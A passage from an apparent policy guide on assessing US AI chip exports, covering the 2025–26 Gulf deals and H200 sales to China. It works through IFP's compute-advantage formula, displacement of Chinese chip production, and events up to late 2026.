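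Refusal would also have offended two governments that Washington wanted as partners. But refusal is easier to reverse than approval. A government that refuses this year can approve next year, although the buyer may have made other plans by then. If it approves and later changes its mind, the chips already delivered remain useful for three to five years.

Approving fewer chips is a middle course, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest how many would be too many. They measure quantities in H100s, the chips that made up the largest AI data centre when they wrote. They think tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim is to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. The equivalent of more than about 400,000 H100s over two years would put Gulf companies on track to build data centres as large as those of the leading developers.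 More than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count a GB200, a slightly older Blackwell product, as about 2.5 H100s. If the chips in the reported deal are about as fast, the arithmetic is:

- G42's reported share: 100,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100s a year, which would pass the 400,000 mark during the second year.
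- Each November 2025 licence: 35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 H100s, less than a quarter of that mark.

These thresholds are about who trains the best models, but fewer chips can matter for other aims. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands of chips would be enough for nuclear weapons modelling, but they think a limit that low would be impractical because so many customers can already rent clusters of that size.

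The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule is a useful comparison because it was a detailed plan for selling the Gulf fewer chips. It would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards build up the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. Trusted American companies could each have put up to 7% of their compute in any one country from a broad group that included the Gulf states. Several hundred thousand chips might therefore have gone to the Gulf under the rule too, so a comparison with the new deals shouldn't use zero as the baseline.

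Officials can also approve chips in stages, with each batch depending on what the buyer has done so far. The Commerce Department did something like this in 2025, when it reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before approving any chips for G42, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The drawback is delay because, as the Middle East Institute points out, a chip is most valuable before the next generation appears. A buyer who waits months for a licence can therefore lose much of the return.

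### Asking for more in return

Schneider thought that the Gulf's alternative to American chips was no chips, rather than chips from Huawei, so the United States could have asked for much more than it did. Schneider suggested charging three times the market price and using part of the premium to triple BIS's budget, requiring the buyers to stop investing in Chinese technology companies, or selling them only chips made in American factories.

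Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also rank limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chips near the top of their list. American investors already face such limits, and billions of dollars from Gulf state funds could speed up Chinese progress considerably. Their other suggestions have less to do with AI. The United States could ask the UAE and Saudi Arabia to end joint military exercises with China, remove Huawei equipment from their phone networks, stop supporting some armed groups or give American forces better access to the region.

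These demands compete with one another. A buyer who pays three times the price for chips has less left to invest in American data centres, and one who gives up Chinese investments may want a discount. The demands also take time to negotiate, and the other side has to accept them. An assessor who says the United States could have got a better deal should therefore name the extra concession and explain why the Gulf states would have agreed to it.

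If they did agree, the chips would go to the same places and use the same electricity as under the actual deal, only somewhat later. This alternative is therefore the easiest to compare with the deal. The difference is the value of the concession minus the harm from the delay and from the risk that the talks fail.

### Leaving the data centres to American companies

The announced plan already has American companies running the campus, and they would reportedly get four fifths of the chips. The US government could go further and license chips only to American companies that own the data centres as well as run them. This could happen about as quickly as the actual deal, since several of these companies already work in the UAE. On the reported numbers, it would move 100,000 chips a year from G42 to American owners. The electricity would still come from the UAE, but more of the capital would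 have to come from the United States.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest a weaker version, in which any Gulf company that gets a very large share of the chips would get them through a joint venture with an American company or as a subsidiary of one. Washington could then hold an American company responsible if the chips ended up with the wrong users. At a minimum, Schneider wanted the large American cloud companies to be able to switch the chips off, and thought the UAE would have accepted this.

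Neither ownership nor an off-switch settles which government has the final say. An American company can stop an Emirati customer from using its chips, but it can't keep the data centre running if the UAE cuts the power. Two of the main arguments for the deals, that they bring in Gulf money and create a loyal Gulf customer, also become weaker if Americans pay for and own everything.

### Selling to Europe, India or East Asian allies

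The US government doesn't sell chips, and it didn't need to approve most sales to the closer allies that critics sometimes say should have got the chips instead. Under the looser practice that BIS has followed since May 2025, most buyers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and India could already get advanced chips without a licence. If Nvidia could not meet all of its orders, each chip that Washington kept from the Gulf would have gone to the next customer in the queue, who might be in Japan or the United States.

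To direct the chips to particular allies, Washington would have to do something new, such as lend those allies money, help them build power plants or ask Nvidia to serve them first. Such programmes would take longer to set up than a licence would take to issue. Allies also differ in what they can offer. India, for example, has many potential users, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that it has no sovereign wealth fund comparable to the Gulf's and is a major site of chip smuggling.

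Gulf investors can fund data centres in Europe. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, is working with Nvidia to develop a site in France that ChinaTalk describes as Europe's largest data centre. A first investment of €8.5 billion is due to bring part of the site into operation in 2028. The money, electricity and chips for a data centre can come from different places, so an assessor can consider options that combine, say, Emirati capital with French power.

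### Building at home

The agreement also included a promise by the UAE to finance American data centres. The United States could have asked for that half alone, with Gulf investors paying for data centres in Texas rather than Abu Dhabi. This option belongs on the list of alternatives, although the investors might have refused because they wanted an AI industry in their own countries.

No single official can carry out this option. BIS could keep the chips in the country by refusing licences, but it can't supply the electricity to run them. That takes power companies, state and local authorities, regulators and often Congress. ChinaTalk, citing work by the think tank IFP, describes new power capacity as the main technological barrier to building American data centres over the next five years.

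The whole Abu Dhabi campus would use the equivalent of about 1% of American power output, which averages roughly 500 gigawatts. That is equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Gulf could offer this power in one place, soon, and without years of arguments over permits.

Building in the UAE saved less time than the debate suggested. Before the Iran war, developers there took an average of about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, compared with about two years in the United States, according to a model that Just Security cites. The gap might be larger for a site of a gigawatt or more, where American developers can struggle to find enough power in one place, but speed alone looks like a weak reason to build abroad.

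### Which other policies to treat as fixed

Mowshowitz called the Gulf deals "second best" at most. The best option, in Mowshowitz's view, was for the United States to make it much easier to build power plants and to stop alienating its allies with its trade policy, so that it would need less electricity and friendship from the Gulf. If it did neither, selling chips to the Gulf might be the best option left.

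Taking those other policies as given, and looking only at competition with China, Mowshowitz thought the deals would be justified if all of the following were true:

- The security arrangements are robust, so that the chips stay under American physical control and Americans decide what happens with the compute. The United States also keeps its leverage and can count on the UAE and Saudi Arabia to remain friends.
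- The United States could not have got a substantially better deal.
- The deals greatly change how many advanced chips the United States or China can put to use. This would be so if American companies would otherwise have lacked the money or electricity for most of the chips, or if China had spare advanced chips and nowhere to run them.
- The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than they appear to be from public information.

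This list is probably too strict. A very valuable partnership might justify a deal even if American companies could have used every chip at home, so strength in one of the last two conditions can partly make up for weakness in the other. The second condition is different because it depends on the alternatives rather than on the deal. A deal that is better than refusing can still be a mistake if the government could have had a better one.

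Whether to treat electricity policy as fixed depends on who is deciding and over what period. A BIS official ruling on a licence can't reform the permits for power lines and should treat them as fixed. The President and Congress can change electricity policy, so they shouldn't. Mowshowitz complains that Sacks had publicly supported several of the policies that made the deals look necessary, which makes it awkward for Sacks to treat them as someone else's responsibility. A reform passed in 2025 would have done little for chips that arrived in 2026, but it could do a lot for a campus that takes five years to fill.

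A simple example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose Nvidia can make only 500,000 chips a year and can sell them either to the UAE or at home. Under the reported terms, American companies would run 400,000 of them in the UAE and G42 would run the other 100,000. If the chips were sold at home without reform, the United States would have enough electricity to run only 300,000, and the other 200,000 would sit idle.

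| Option | Working chips run by American companies | Working chips run by G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the chips, no reform | 300,000 | 0 |
| Send all the chips to the UAE | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Send only the 200,000 that lack power at home | 460,000 | 40,000 |
| Keep all the chips, with reform | 500,000 | 0 |

The full deal gives American companies 100,000 more working chips than keeping them all at home if electricity policy can't change, but 100,000 fewer if reform is possible. An assessor who gives reform an even chance of succeeding in time would expect keeping all the chips at home to yield 400,000 working chips, the same number American companies would run under the deal.

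The third row, where only the surplus chips go abroad, is easy to miss. It beats the full deal even without reform, because the chips that have power at home stay there and American companies still get four fifths of the exported ones. A shortage of electricity is therefore an argument for exporting only the chips that would otherwise be idle.

The example treats a chip in Abu Dhabi as equal to one in Virginia if an American company runs it. Many critics would object to that, and the events of 2026 gave them another reason to.

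### What had happened by December 2026

The chips arrived slowly. Humain received at least some of its Blackwells in December 2025. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security, which attributes the delay to disputes within the US government. In practice, then, Washington had approved fewer chips, in stages, though partly because of those disputes.

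Then the July 2026 rule freed G42 and Core42 from licences and set no limit on the number of chips they could buy, so BIS gave up its power to release chips to the main buyer batch by batch. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need approval. The law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the UAE's move to a more favoured group of countries doesn't by itself free AI chip exports from licence requirements.

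It is uncertain what Washington gained in exchange. The UAE has reportedly promised to turn G42 into a company owned mostly by American investors, which would bring the arrangement closer to leaving the data centres to Americans. Just Security found no new security commitments by the UAE to the United States and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The rule, published in the Federal Register, cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran and Emirati investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion".

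That figure is about 26 times the $38 billion of direct investment recorded a year earlier, so the two almost certainly measure different things. The rule does not break the figure down or name any American data centre that the UAE has financed under the agreement. Unlike the other investment promises, this one would be easy to check if the governments or the companies identified the sites and their size, but an assessor should not count it as kept until they do.

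The war did more damage to the plans than the licence delays did. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the conflict, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when missiles struck its data centres in Bahrain again.

Just Security also assumes that the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and adds war insurance costing 0.5% of the capital investment each year. Under these assumptions, which it calls relatively conservative, a data centre in the UAE probably earns a lower return than one in the United States. The delay would also turn the UAE's two-month lead in building time into a four-month lag.

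In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cited six people familiar with a rethink of the 5-gigawatt project. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. This should make the data centres harder to destroy in one attack, but probably also more expensive, and American inspectors would have more places to visit.

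Construction has continued anyway. By December 2026, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and was preparing to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. This progress is close to the original schedule, but 200 megawatts is only 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts.

Saudi Arabia is further from its targets. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October for about 27,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the 600,000 Humain had said it would buy, and up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. Just Security had already reported signs of weaker demand in the region, where most new deals use existing AI rather than try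 to build the best models. If Gulf companies want fewer chips than Washington feared, a strict limit would have protected less than its supporters expected, but it would have cost Nvidia fewer sales.

Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 is unlikely to undo the agreements. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the two Carnegie analysts, expects the company to honour its existing contracts but announce fewer new ones, and to look more closely at who uses its chips. Washington's next big choice comes in April 2027, when the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire. BIS can then let them lapse, renew them as they are, or go back to approving chips in batches and ask for something in return.

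## Calculating how a sale changes each side's computing power

After listing the alternatives, an assessor needs to work out how much compute each one would give each country. The most useful model is IFP's October 2025 study of the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China. President Trump refused the sale the following month, so nobody can check the study's forecasts for that chip. But the method works for other chips, and it needs only four inputs and some arithmetic.

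### The formula

IFP compares the compute that American and Chinese companies acquire in a single year, 2026. To add up different chips, it converts them into B300-equivalents by their total processing performance (TPP). A B30A counts as half a B300, and an H200 as 15,832 / 60,000, or about 0.26. The inputs are:

- Q, the year's planned output of US-designed chips: 6.89 million B300-equivalents
- d, the year's output of Chinese-designed chips: 0.167 million
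- s, the quantity of US-designed chips that reaches China, legally or not, as a share of Q
- the share of the remaining US-designed chips that goes to American buyers: 75%, with the other 25% going to partner countries

If no US-designed chips reach China, American companies get 0.75 × 6.89 = 5.17 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies get 0.167 million. The US compute advantage is 5.17 / 0.167, or about 31.

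If China does buy some, the result depends on whether the factories can make more. Supply is elastic if Chinese orders lead to extra chips, and inelastic if they only take chips from other buyers. Suppose Nvidia normally makes eight chips, of which Americans buy six and partners two, and then China orders four. With elastic supply, Nvidia makes 12 chips and Americans still get six. With inelastic supply, only four chips are left after China's purchase, and Americans get three of them. In general:

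Advantage with elastic supply = 0.75Q / (d + sQ)

Advantage with inelastic supply = 0.75Q(1 − s) / (d + sQ)

The only difference is the factor (1 − s). Elasticity therefore hardly matters for a small sale, but it cuts the advantage almost in half if 45% of the chips go to China.

IFP gives two reasons why supply might be inelastic. TSMC or the makers of high-speed memory might be working at full capacity. Or Chinese companies that rent compute from American cloud companies might buy their own chips instead, so the cloud companies would need fewer. The second reason shows a weakness in the measure, which counts a chip that an American company rents to a Chinese developer as American compute, even though the Chinese developer uses it. If that developer buys its own chip instead, the measured American advantage falls by more than anyone's ability to train models changes.

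### Where the inputs come from

To estimate Q, IFP started with forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and its average chip prices, which implied an output of 2.31 million B300-equivalents in 2025. It then assumed the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which would require 4.34 million new ones. Nvidia uses about 63% of TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Nearly all US-designed AI chips go through this step, so IFP divided 4.34 million by 0.63 to include the chips of Google, Amazon, AMD and others.

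The figure for d is less certain. IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026, 62,000 B300-equivalents from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg, then added 50% for other Chinese designers. Such forecasts mostly come from models of factory capacity rather than counts of finished chips. IFP also estimates that China will make enough memory in 2026 for only 55,000 B300-equivalents, so the rest would need memory from stockpiles or abroad. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained TSMC processors and Korean memory.

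IFP considers three sizes of legal sale. In the smallest, China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, the same as its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Other American companies sell nothing, so s = 0.26 × 0.63 = 16.4%. In the middle scenario, Chinese companies stockpile Nvidia's chips and buy 45% of its planned output, so s is 28.4%. The precedent for the 45% is 2024, when several makers of chipmaking equipment earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The largest scenario applies the 45% to all US-designed chips. This would require companies such as Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips, to sell them to China or build large data centres there.

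IFP assumes that China smuggles in 4% of US-designed chip output. The think tank CNAS estimated that China smuggled in 140,000 chips in 2024, which would be about 4% of that year's output if they were all H100s.

| What reaches China | s | Advantage, elastic supply | Advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only | 4% | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 16.4% | 4.0 | 3.3 |
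| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 28.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all planned US-designed output | 45% | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the third row, for example, China buys 0.164 × 6.89 = 1.13 million B300-equivalents and makes 0.167 million, for a total of 1.30 million. With elastic supply, American companies still get 5.17 million, an advantage of 5.17 / 1.30 = 4.0. With inelastic supply, they get 5.17 × 0.836 = 4.32 million, and the advantage is 3.3. In the bottom right cell, China gets about 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

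(For the largest sale with elastic supply, IFP's text says that China buys 31% of the planned chips. That seems to be a slip. If China orders 45 chips on top of a planned 100, it gets 45 out of 145, which is 31% of actual output, and only 45% of planned output gives IFP's result of 1.6.)

### Why the baseline should include smuggling

IFP's summary highlights a fall in the advantage from 31 to less than 4. The starting figure of 31 assumes that nobody evades the ban, but smugglers did evade the ban the United States had. IFP estimates that smuggling alone would reduce the advantage to about 11.7. Starting from 11.7, the smallest sale cuts the advantage by a factor of about three, rather than nearly eight.

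The same correction applies to the number of chips. IFP assumes that Chinese companies would stop smuggling Blackwells if they could buy them legally. In the smallest sale, 1.13 million legal B300-equivalents would therefore replace 0.28 million smuggled ones, a net gain of 0.85 million.

A ban with no smuggling is still worth considering as a separate option. But it requires both refusing the sale and enforcing the ban much better, and better enforcement has its own costs and may not work.

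### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the advantage with elastic supply if Chinese output is half or twice IFP's estimate.

| Share reaching China | d = 0.084 million | d = 0.167 million | d = 0.334 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 31 | 15 |
| 4% | 14.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| 16.4% | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 28.4% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

With no imports, the result depends heavily on Chinese output, d, which is the input that analysts know least about. If Chinese companies could make only the 55,000 B300-equivalents that their memory supply allows, the advantage would be 94 instead of 31. After a large sale, d matters much less. Doubling Chinese output lowers the advantage from 4.0 to 3.5, while doubling the smallest sale lowers it to 2.1.

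An assessor can therefore be fairly confident about the advantage after a large sale and still be unsure how much the sale reduced it. If Chinese companies made ten times as many chips as IFP estimated, the smallest sale would lower the advantage only from 2.7 to 1.8. People who think Huawei makes far more chips than IFP estimated have less reason to worry about sales, but they should also think the United States has a smaller lead to protect.

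Changes in Q have little effect as long as s is a fixed share of it, because both countries' chip supplies then rise or fall together. But a licence usually sets a number of chips, and a fixed number matters less as output grows. If US-designed output doubled, the same 1.13 million B300-equivalents would leave an advantage of 8.0 instead of 4.0. A limit that looks dangerous one year can be fairly harmless two years later, which is a reason to recalculate it regularly.

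The 75% depends partly on whose chips the assessor counts. Adding partners' chips to the American total raises every figure for the advantage by a third. The Gulf agreements make this choice harder because American companies would run most of the chips in Abu Dhabi. An assessor could count those chips as American, based on who runs them, or as a partner's, based on where they are.

Ratios can also make a small number of chips look like a large change. The first 0.28 million B300-equivalents that China smuggles in cut the advantage from 31 to 11.7. Adding the same number to the smallest sale would cut it only from 4.0 to 3.3, even though those chips could train just as many models. It therefore helps to report the number of chips alongside the ratio.

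### New chips and the total stock

The calculation so far covers only chips made in 2026, but developers can also use the chips they already own. IFP put the US lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one in 2025.

A rough calculation shows how much the older chips matter. IFP estimates that the stock of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 3.34 million B300s. Dividing by Nvidia's share of 0.63 gives 5.3 million for all US-designed chips. If American companies had bought their usual 75%, they would own about 4.0 million. If that were five times China's stock, China would have about 0.8 million.

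| | US stock (millions) | Chinese stock (millions) | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| End of 2026, smuggling only | 9.1 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| End of 2026, smallest B30A sale | 9.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

The sale looks less drastic by this measure, because it lowers the advantage from 7.4 to 4.4 instead of from 11.7 to 4.0. But unlike the figures for new chips alone, the table also shows that the American lead would have grown during 2026 without the sale and shrunk slightly with it.

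The total stock better measures what developers can do at a given moment, while new chips show where the balance is heading. The difference between the two shrinks quickly when output grows this fast, since more than half of the American stock at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. Older chips also lose value. IFP found that developers had trained leading models on each recent generation for about four years, and it expected that period to shorten as Nvidia releases new generations faster.

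### What changes for the H200

IFP published its study of the H200 on 7 December 2025, a day before Trump announced the sale. The study used the same basic method with three changes.

In its H200 scenarios, IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much as in the B30A scenarios but get only 70% of the compute, because an H200 cluster costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same training performance. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies in each scenario. Another change from the B30A scenarios is that smuggling continues, because Chinese companies that can legally buy H200s still want Blackwells.

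The third change concerns number formats. A B300 calculates three times as fast with 4-bit numbers (FP4) as with 8-bit numbers (FP8), but less precisely. Its TPP of 60,000 is based on FP4, which Hopper and Huawei chips can't use. In FP8, its TPP is only 40,000.

If nobody uses FP4, each Chinese chip is therefore worth 1.5 times as many B300s as before. Chinese output rises from 0.167 million to 0.25 million B300-equivalents, and the American advantage with no sale and no smuggling falls from 31 to 21. If American developers use FP4 fully, IFP counts about 70% of new US compute as able to benefit, and each of those chips does three times as much work as in FP8. This multiplies American compute by 0.3 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 and raises the advantage from 21 to IFP's figure of 49, allowing for rounding.

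IFP's study gives inconsistent ranges for the advantage after unlimited H200 sales. The summary gives a range of 6.7 to 1.2. The main text gives two ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1, and appears to say that both apply if American companies use FP4.

Recalculating the smallest sale shows which range includes FP4. In FP8, China makes 0.25 million B300-equivalents, buys H200s equivalent to 0.7 × 1.13 = 0.79 million and smuggles in 0.28 million, for a total of 1.32 million. The American advantage is 5.17 / 1.32 = 3.9. In FP4, American compute rises to 5.17 × 2.4 = 12.4 million. The smuggled Blackwells count for three times as much as before, which brings China's total to 1.87 million and the American advantage to 12.4 / 1.87 = 6.6. These results are close to IFP's 4.0 and 6.7, so the range of 4.0 to 1.3 must be the one without FP4. Whether the bottom of that range is 1.2 or 1.3 makes no practical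 difference.

For 2026, the FP8 range was probably the better guide. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that do not support 4-bit training. OpenAI used FP4 for its GPT-OSS model, but combined it with more precise formats in a way that could not use the B300's extra speed. Earlier formats took three to four years to become widespread.

IFP estimates that Blackwell systems are about 1.7 times as good as the H200 at inference for the same money, far less than the 30 times that Nvidia advertised without adjusting for price. If Nvidia's figure were typical, selling H200s would hardly matter. IFP divides the 30 by 2 because the test used FP4, by 3.5 because it favoured Blackwell's tighter network connections, and by 2.5 because a Blackwell costs more. The network adjustment favours the H200, however, because it assumes that Chinese companies could link H200s in much larger groups than Nvidia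 now supports. IFP thinks this is possible but doesn't show it.

When supply is inelastic, making H200s can reduce the world's total compute as well as redistribute it. An H200 needs much of the same memory and packaging capacity as a Blackwell, and it contains one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the calculating), while a B300 contains two. If dies are the bottleneck, making two H200s means making roughly one fewer B300, and the two H200s together have about half of that B300's TPP. IFP thought this made Nvidia less likely to reserve a large part of its scarce capacity for China.

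### From approval to halt

The scenarios assumed that the United States would not limit the number of H200s, but it did. By May 2026, the US government had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The licences allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

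Ten allowances of 100,000 H200s each add up to one million chips. Measured by TPP, that equals 0.26 million B300s, which is about the same as IFP's estimate of smuggling. Measured by FP8 performance, it equals 0.40 million. Even if Chinese companies had bought every chip they were allowed, they would have got about half the compute in IFP's smallest H200 scenario.

Chinese companies bought far fewer chips because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, made them ask for permission. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, decides on each purchase separately. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The same month, The Information reported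 that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The officials wanted companies to use these chips for training and to rely mainly on Chinese processors for inference.

ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in the summer. Regulators told companies to keep most of the rest of their allowances in Hong Kong, which lacks enough electricity to run the chips. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier, they would be worth $18 billion.

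Nvidia had expected no revenue from data-centre processors in China in the quarter to 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there before it stopped shipping them. Those sales made up 2.2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter. In the smallest-sale scenario in IFP's B30A study, China provides 22% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which would have been about $24 billion that quarter.

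The value of the sales also suggests that most of the chips in Hong Kong were unsold. If Nvidia had counted them all as sales to China, its revenue there would have been several times higher.

### Which assumption failed

IFP was right that Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. At the exchange rates then, that was roughly $115,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server.

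Chinese companies also tried to buy a weaker Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, which complies with the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion. By November, orders had reached 6 million, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so true demand was probably lower, though still clearly large.

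The failed assumption was that the Chinese government would let companies import the chips they wanted. IFP knew that Beijing had already blocked the H20, but expected such restrictions to be brief or limited because China could not make enough chips of its own. That expectation may still prove right, but for most of 2026 Beijing accepted a severe shortage rather than allow large imports.

The RTX orders also provide some evidence that supply, at least of this card, is inelastic over a few months. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the first 3 million. Radar Digital put expected deliveries over four months at about 1% of the 6 million and attributed this to limited production capacity.

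Factories have already made the H200s in Hong Kong, so their effect now depends on who gets them, and elasticity no longer matters. By TPP, the 600,000 chips equal 160,000 B300-equivalents. They would add about 3% to the new compute that IFP expected American companies to acquire in 2026, but about 36% to China's smaller total, which includes smuggled chips.

By IFP's figures, the sale of 80,000 H200s lowered the American advantage only from 11.7 to 11.1 and brought the US government about $0.6 billion. Supporters can cite the small harm in the sale's defense, but both the harm and the revenue were small mainly because Beijing chose to limit the quantity. The policy would have let China take many more chips, up to the American limits.

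The small sale also does not show that IFP's calculation was wrong. The scenarios describe what happens if China buys a given quantity, and they can be accurate even though China bought far less. But no single scenario should be treated as a forecast. Suppose an assessor in December 2025 had thought there was a 70% chance that China would buy 80,000 H200s and a 30% chance that it would buy the full million. The expected purchase would have been 0.7 × 80,000 + 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 356,000 chips, with 300,000 of those coming from the less likely outcome. That assessor could reasonably have opposed the sale while thinking it would probably be small.

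### Updating the figures for late 2026

Nvidia's accounts suggest that IFP's estimate of Q was slightly low. IFP expected Nvidia's output, measured in B300-equivalents, to grow 1.88-fold in 2026. Nvidia's revenue in the first three quarters of its financial year was $293.6 billion, 1.99 times as much as a year earlier. If the output of all US-designed chips grew at the same rate as Nvidia's revenue, Q would be 3.67 × 1.99 = 7.3 million. The true value of Q could be higher, because newer chips usually do more work per dollar, or lower if Nvidia raised its prices.

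Estimates of Chinese output are harder to update. In its H200 study, IFP cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would increase its production of dies for Huawei about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. But a memory shortage could keep many of those dies out of finished chips. The table therefore uses both IFP's original estimate of Chinese output and double that figure. It counts chips by TPP, assumes elastic supply and keeps smuggling at 4% of US-designed output.

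| Licensed H200s that reach China and run there | Advantage if d = 0.167 million | Advantage if d = 0.334 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 8.7 |
| 80,000, the estimated sales to October | 11.4 | 8.5 |
| 680,000, if China also admits the chips in Hong Kong | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 million, the full allowances of ten companies | 7.6 | 6.2 |

Counting computing power in FP8 changes the size of the advantage more than it changes the pattern across scenarios. With d at IFP's original estimate, the advantage would be 10.1 without the sale and 9.5 with it.

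Uncertainty about Chinese output shifts the estimated advantage by about three points in the first two rows, several times more than the actual sales did. Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would shift it by a similar amount. Besides Beijing's permission, that would require Nvidia to resume shipments, and the American rule would allow all 600,000 only if US customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s.

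## Judging whether the buyer would get or make chips anyway

The calculations so far assume that China makes the same number of chips no matter how many it imports, but supporters of sales argue that a Chinese company that buys H200s buys fewer chips from Huawei, which then has less money to develop better ones. If they are right, a sale adds less to Chinese compute than it seems to, and might even reduce it in the long run.

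### Displacement

Displacement is the share of an exported quantity that replaces chips the buyer would otherwise have made or bought elsewhere:

Chips added = chips exported × (1 − displacement)

Legal exports can replace smuggled chips as well as Chinese ones. In IFP's smallest B30A scenario, 1.13 million legal B300-equivalents replaced 0.28 million smuggled ones, so 25% of the legal exports displaced other chips before counting any effect on Huawei.

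How much imports displace Chinese-made chips depends on how makers and buyers respond to prices. Imports lower prices, so Chinese companies make fewer chips and customers buy more in total. Suppose 100,000 imported chips lead Chinese makers to cut output by 20,000 chips of the same performance, and total purchases rise by 80,000. Displacement is then 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%.

If Chinese factories could still sell everything they make, they would not cut production, and displacement would be zero. Displacement would approach 100% if customers needed a fixed amount of compute and Chinese makers had enough spare capacity to supply it. Effects over several years are harder to estimate because imports can also change how much Chinese companies invest and how quickly their software improves.

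### The case for selling

Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding this market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Part of the argument is that customers Nvidia loses can pay for Huawei's next chip. The other part is that they can help Huawei improve its software. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind, according to Epoch AI. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But a ban on Nvidia chips pushes more developers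 to use CANN, and as they use it, they find more faults that Huawei can fix.

DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same code interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The article also says Nvidia warned investors in August that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers.

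The software argument is the stronger of the two because it holds even if Huawei sells every Ascend chip it makes. Programmers who can get Nvidia chips have less reason to spend time making Ascends work.

Supporters of sales often cite market share, which can be misleading because a Chinese company's share can rise even as China gets fewer chips. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and Huawei sells five. If a ban cuts Nvidia's sales to zero and Huawei expands to 20, Huawei's share rises from 5% to 100%, but China gets 80% fewer chips. Whether that is a good result depends on whether the goal is to protect American market share or to slow Chinese AI.

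### The reply: Huawei is short of parts, not customers

US and allied controls make it harder for China to get both processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside them. SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, can't buy the most advanced manufacturing equipment, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

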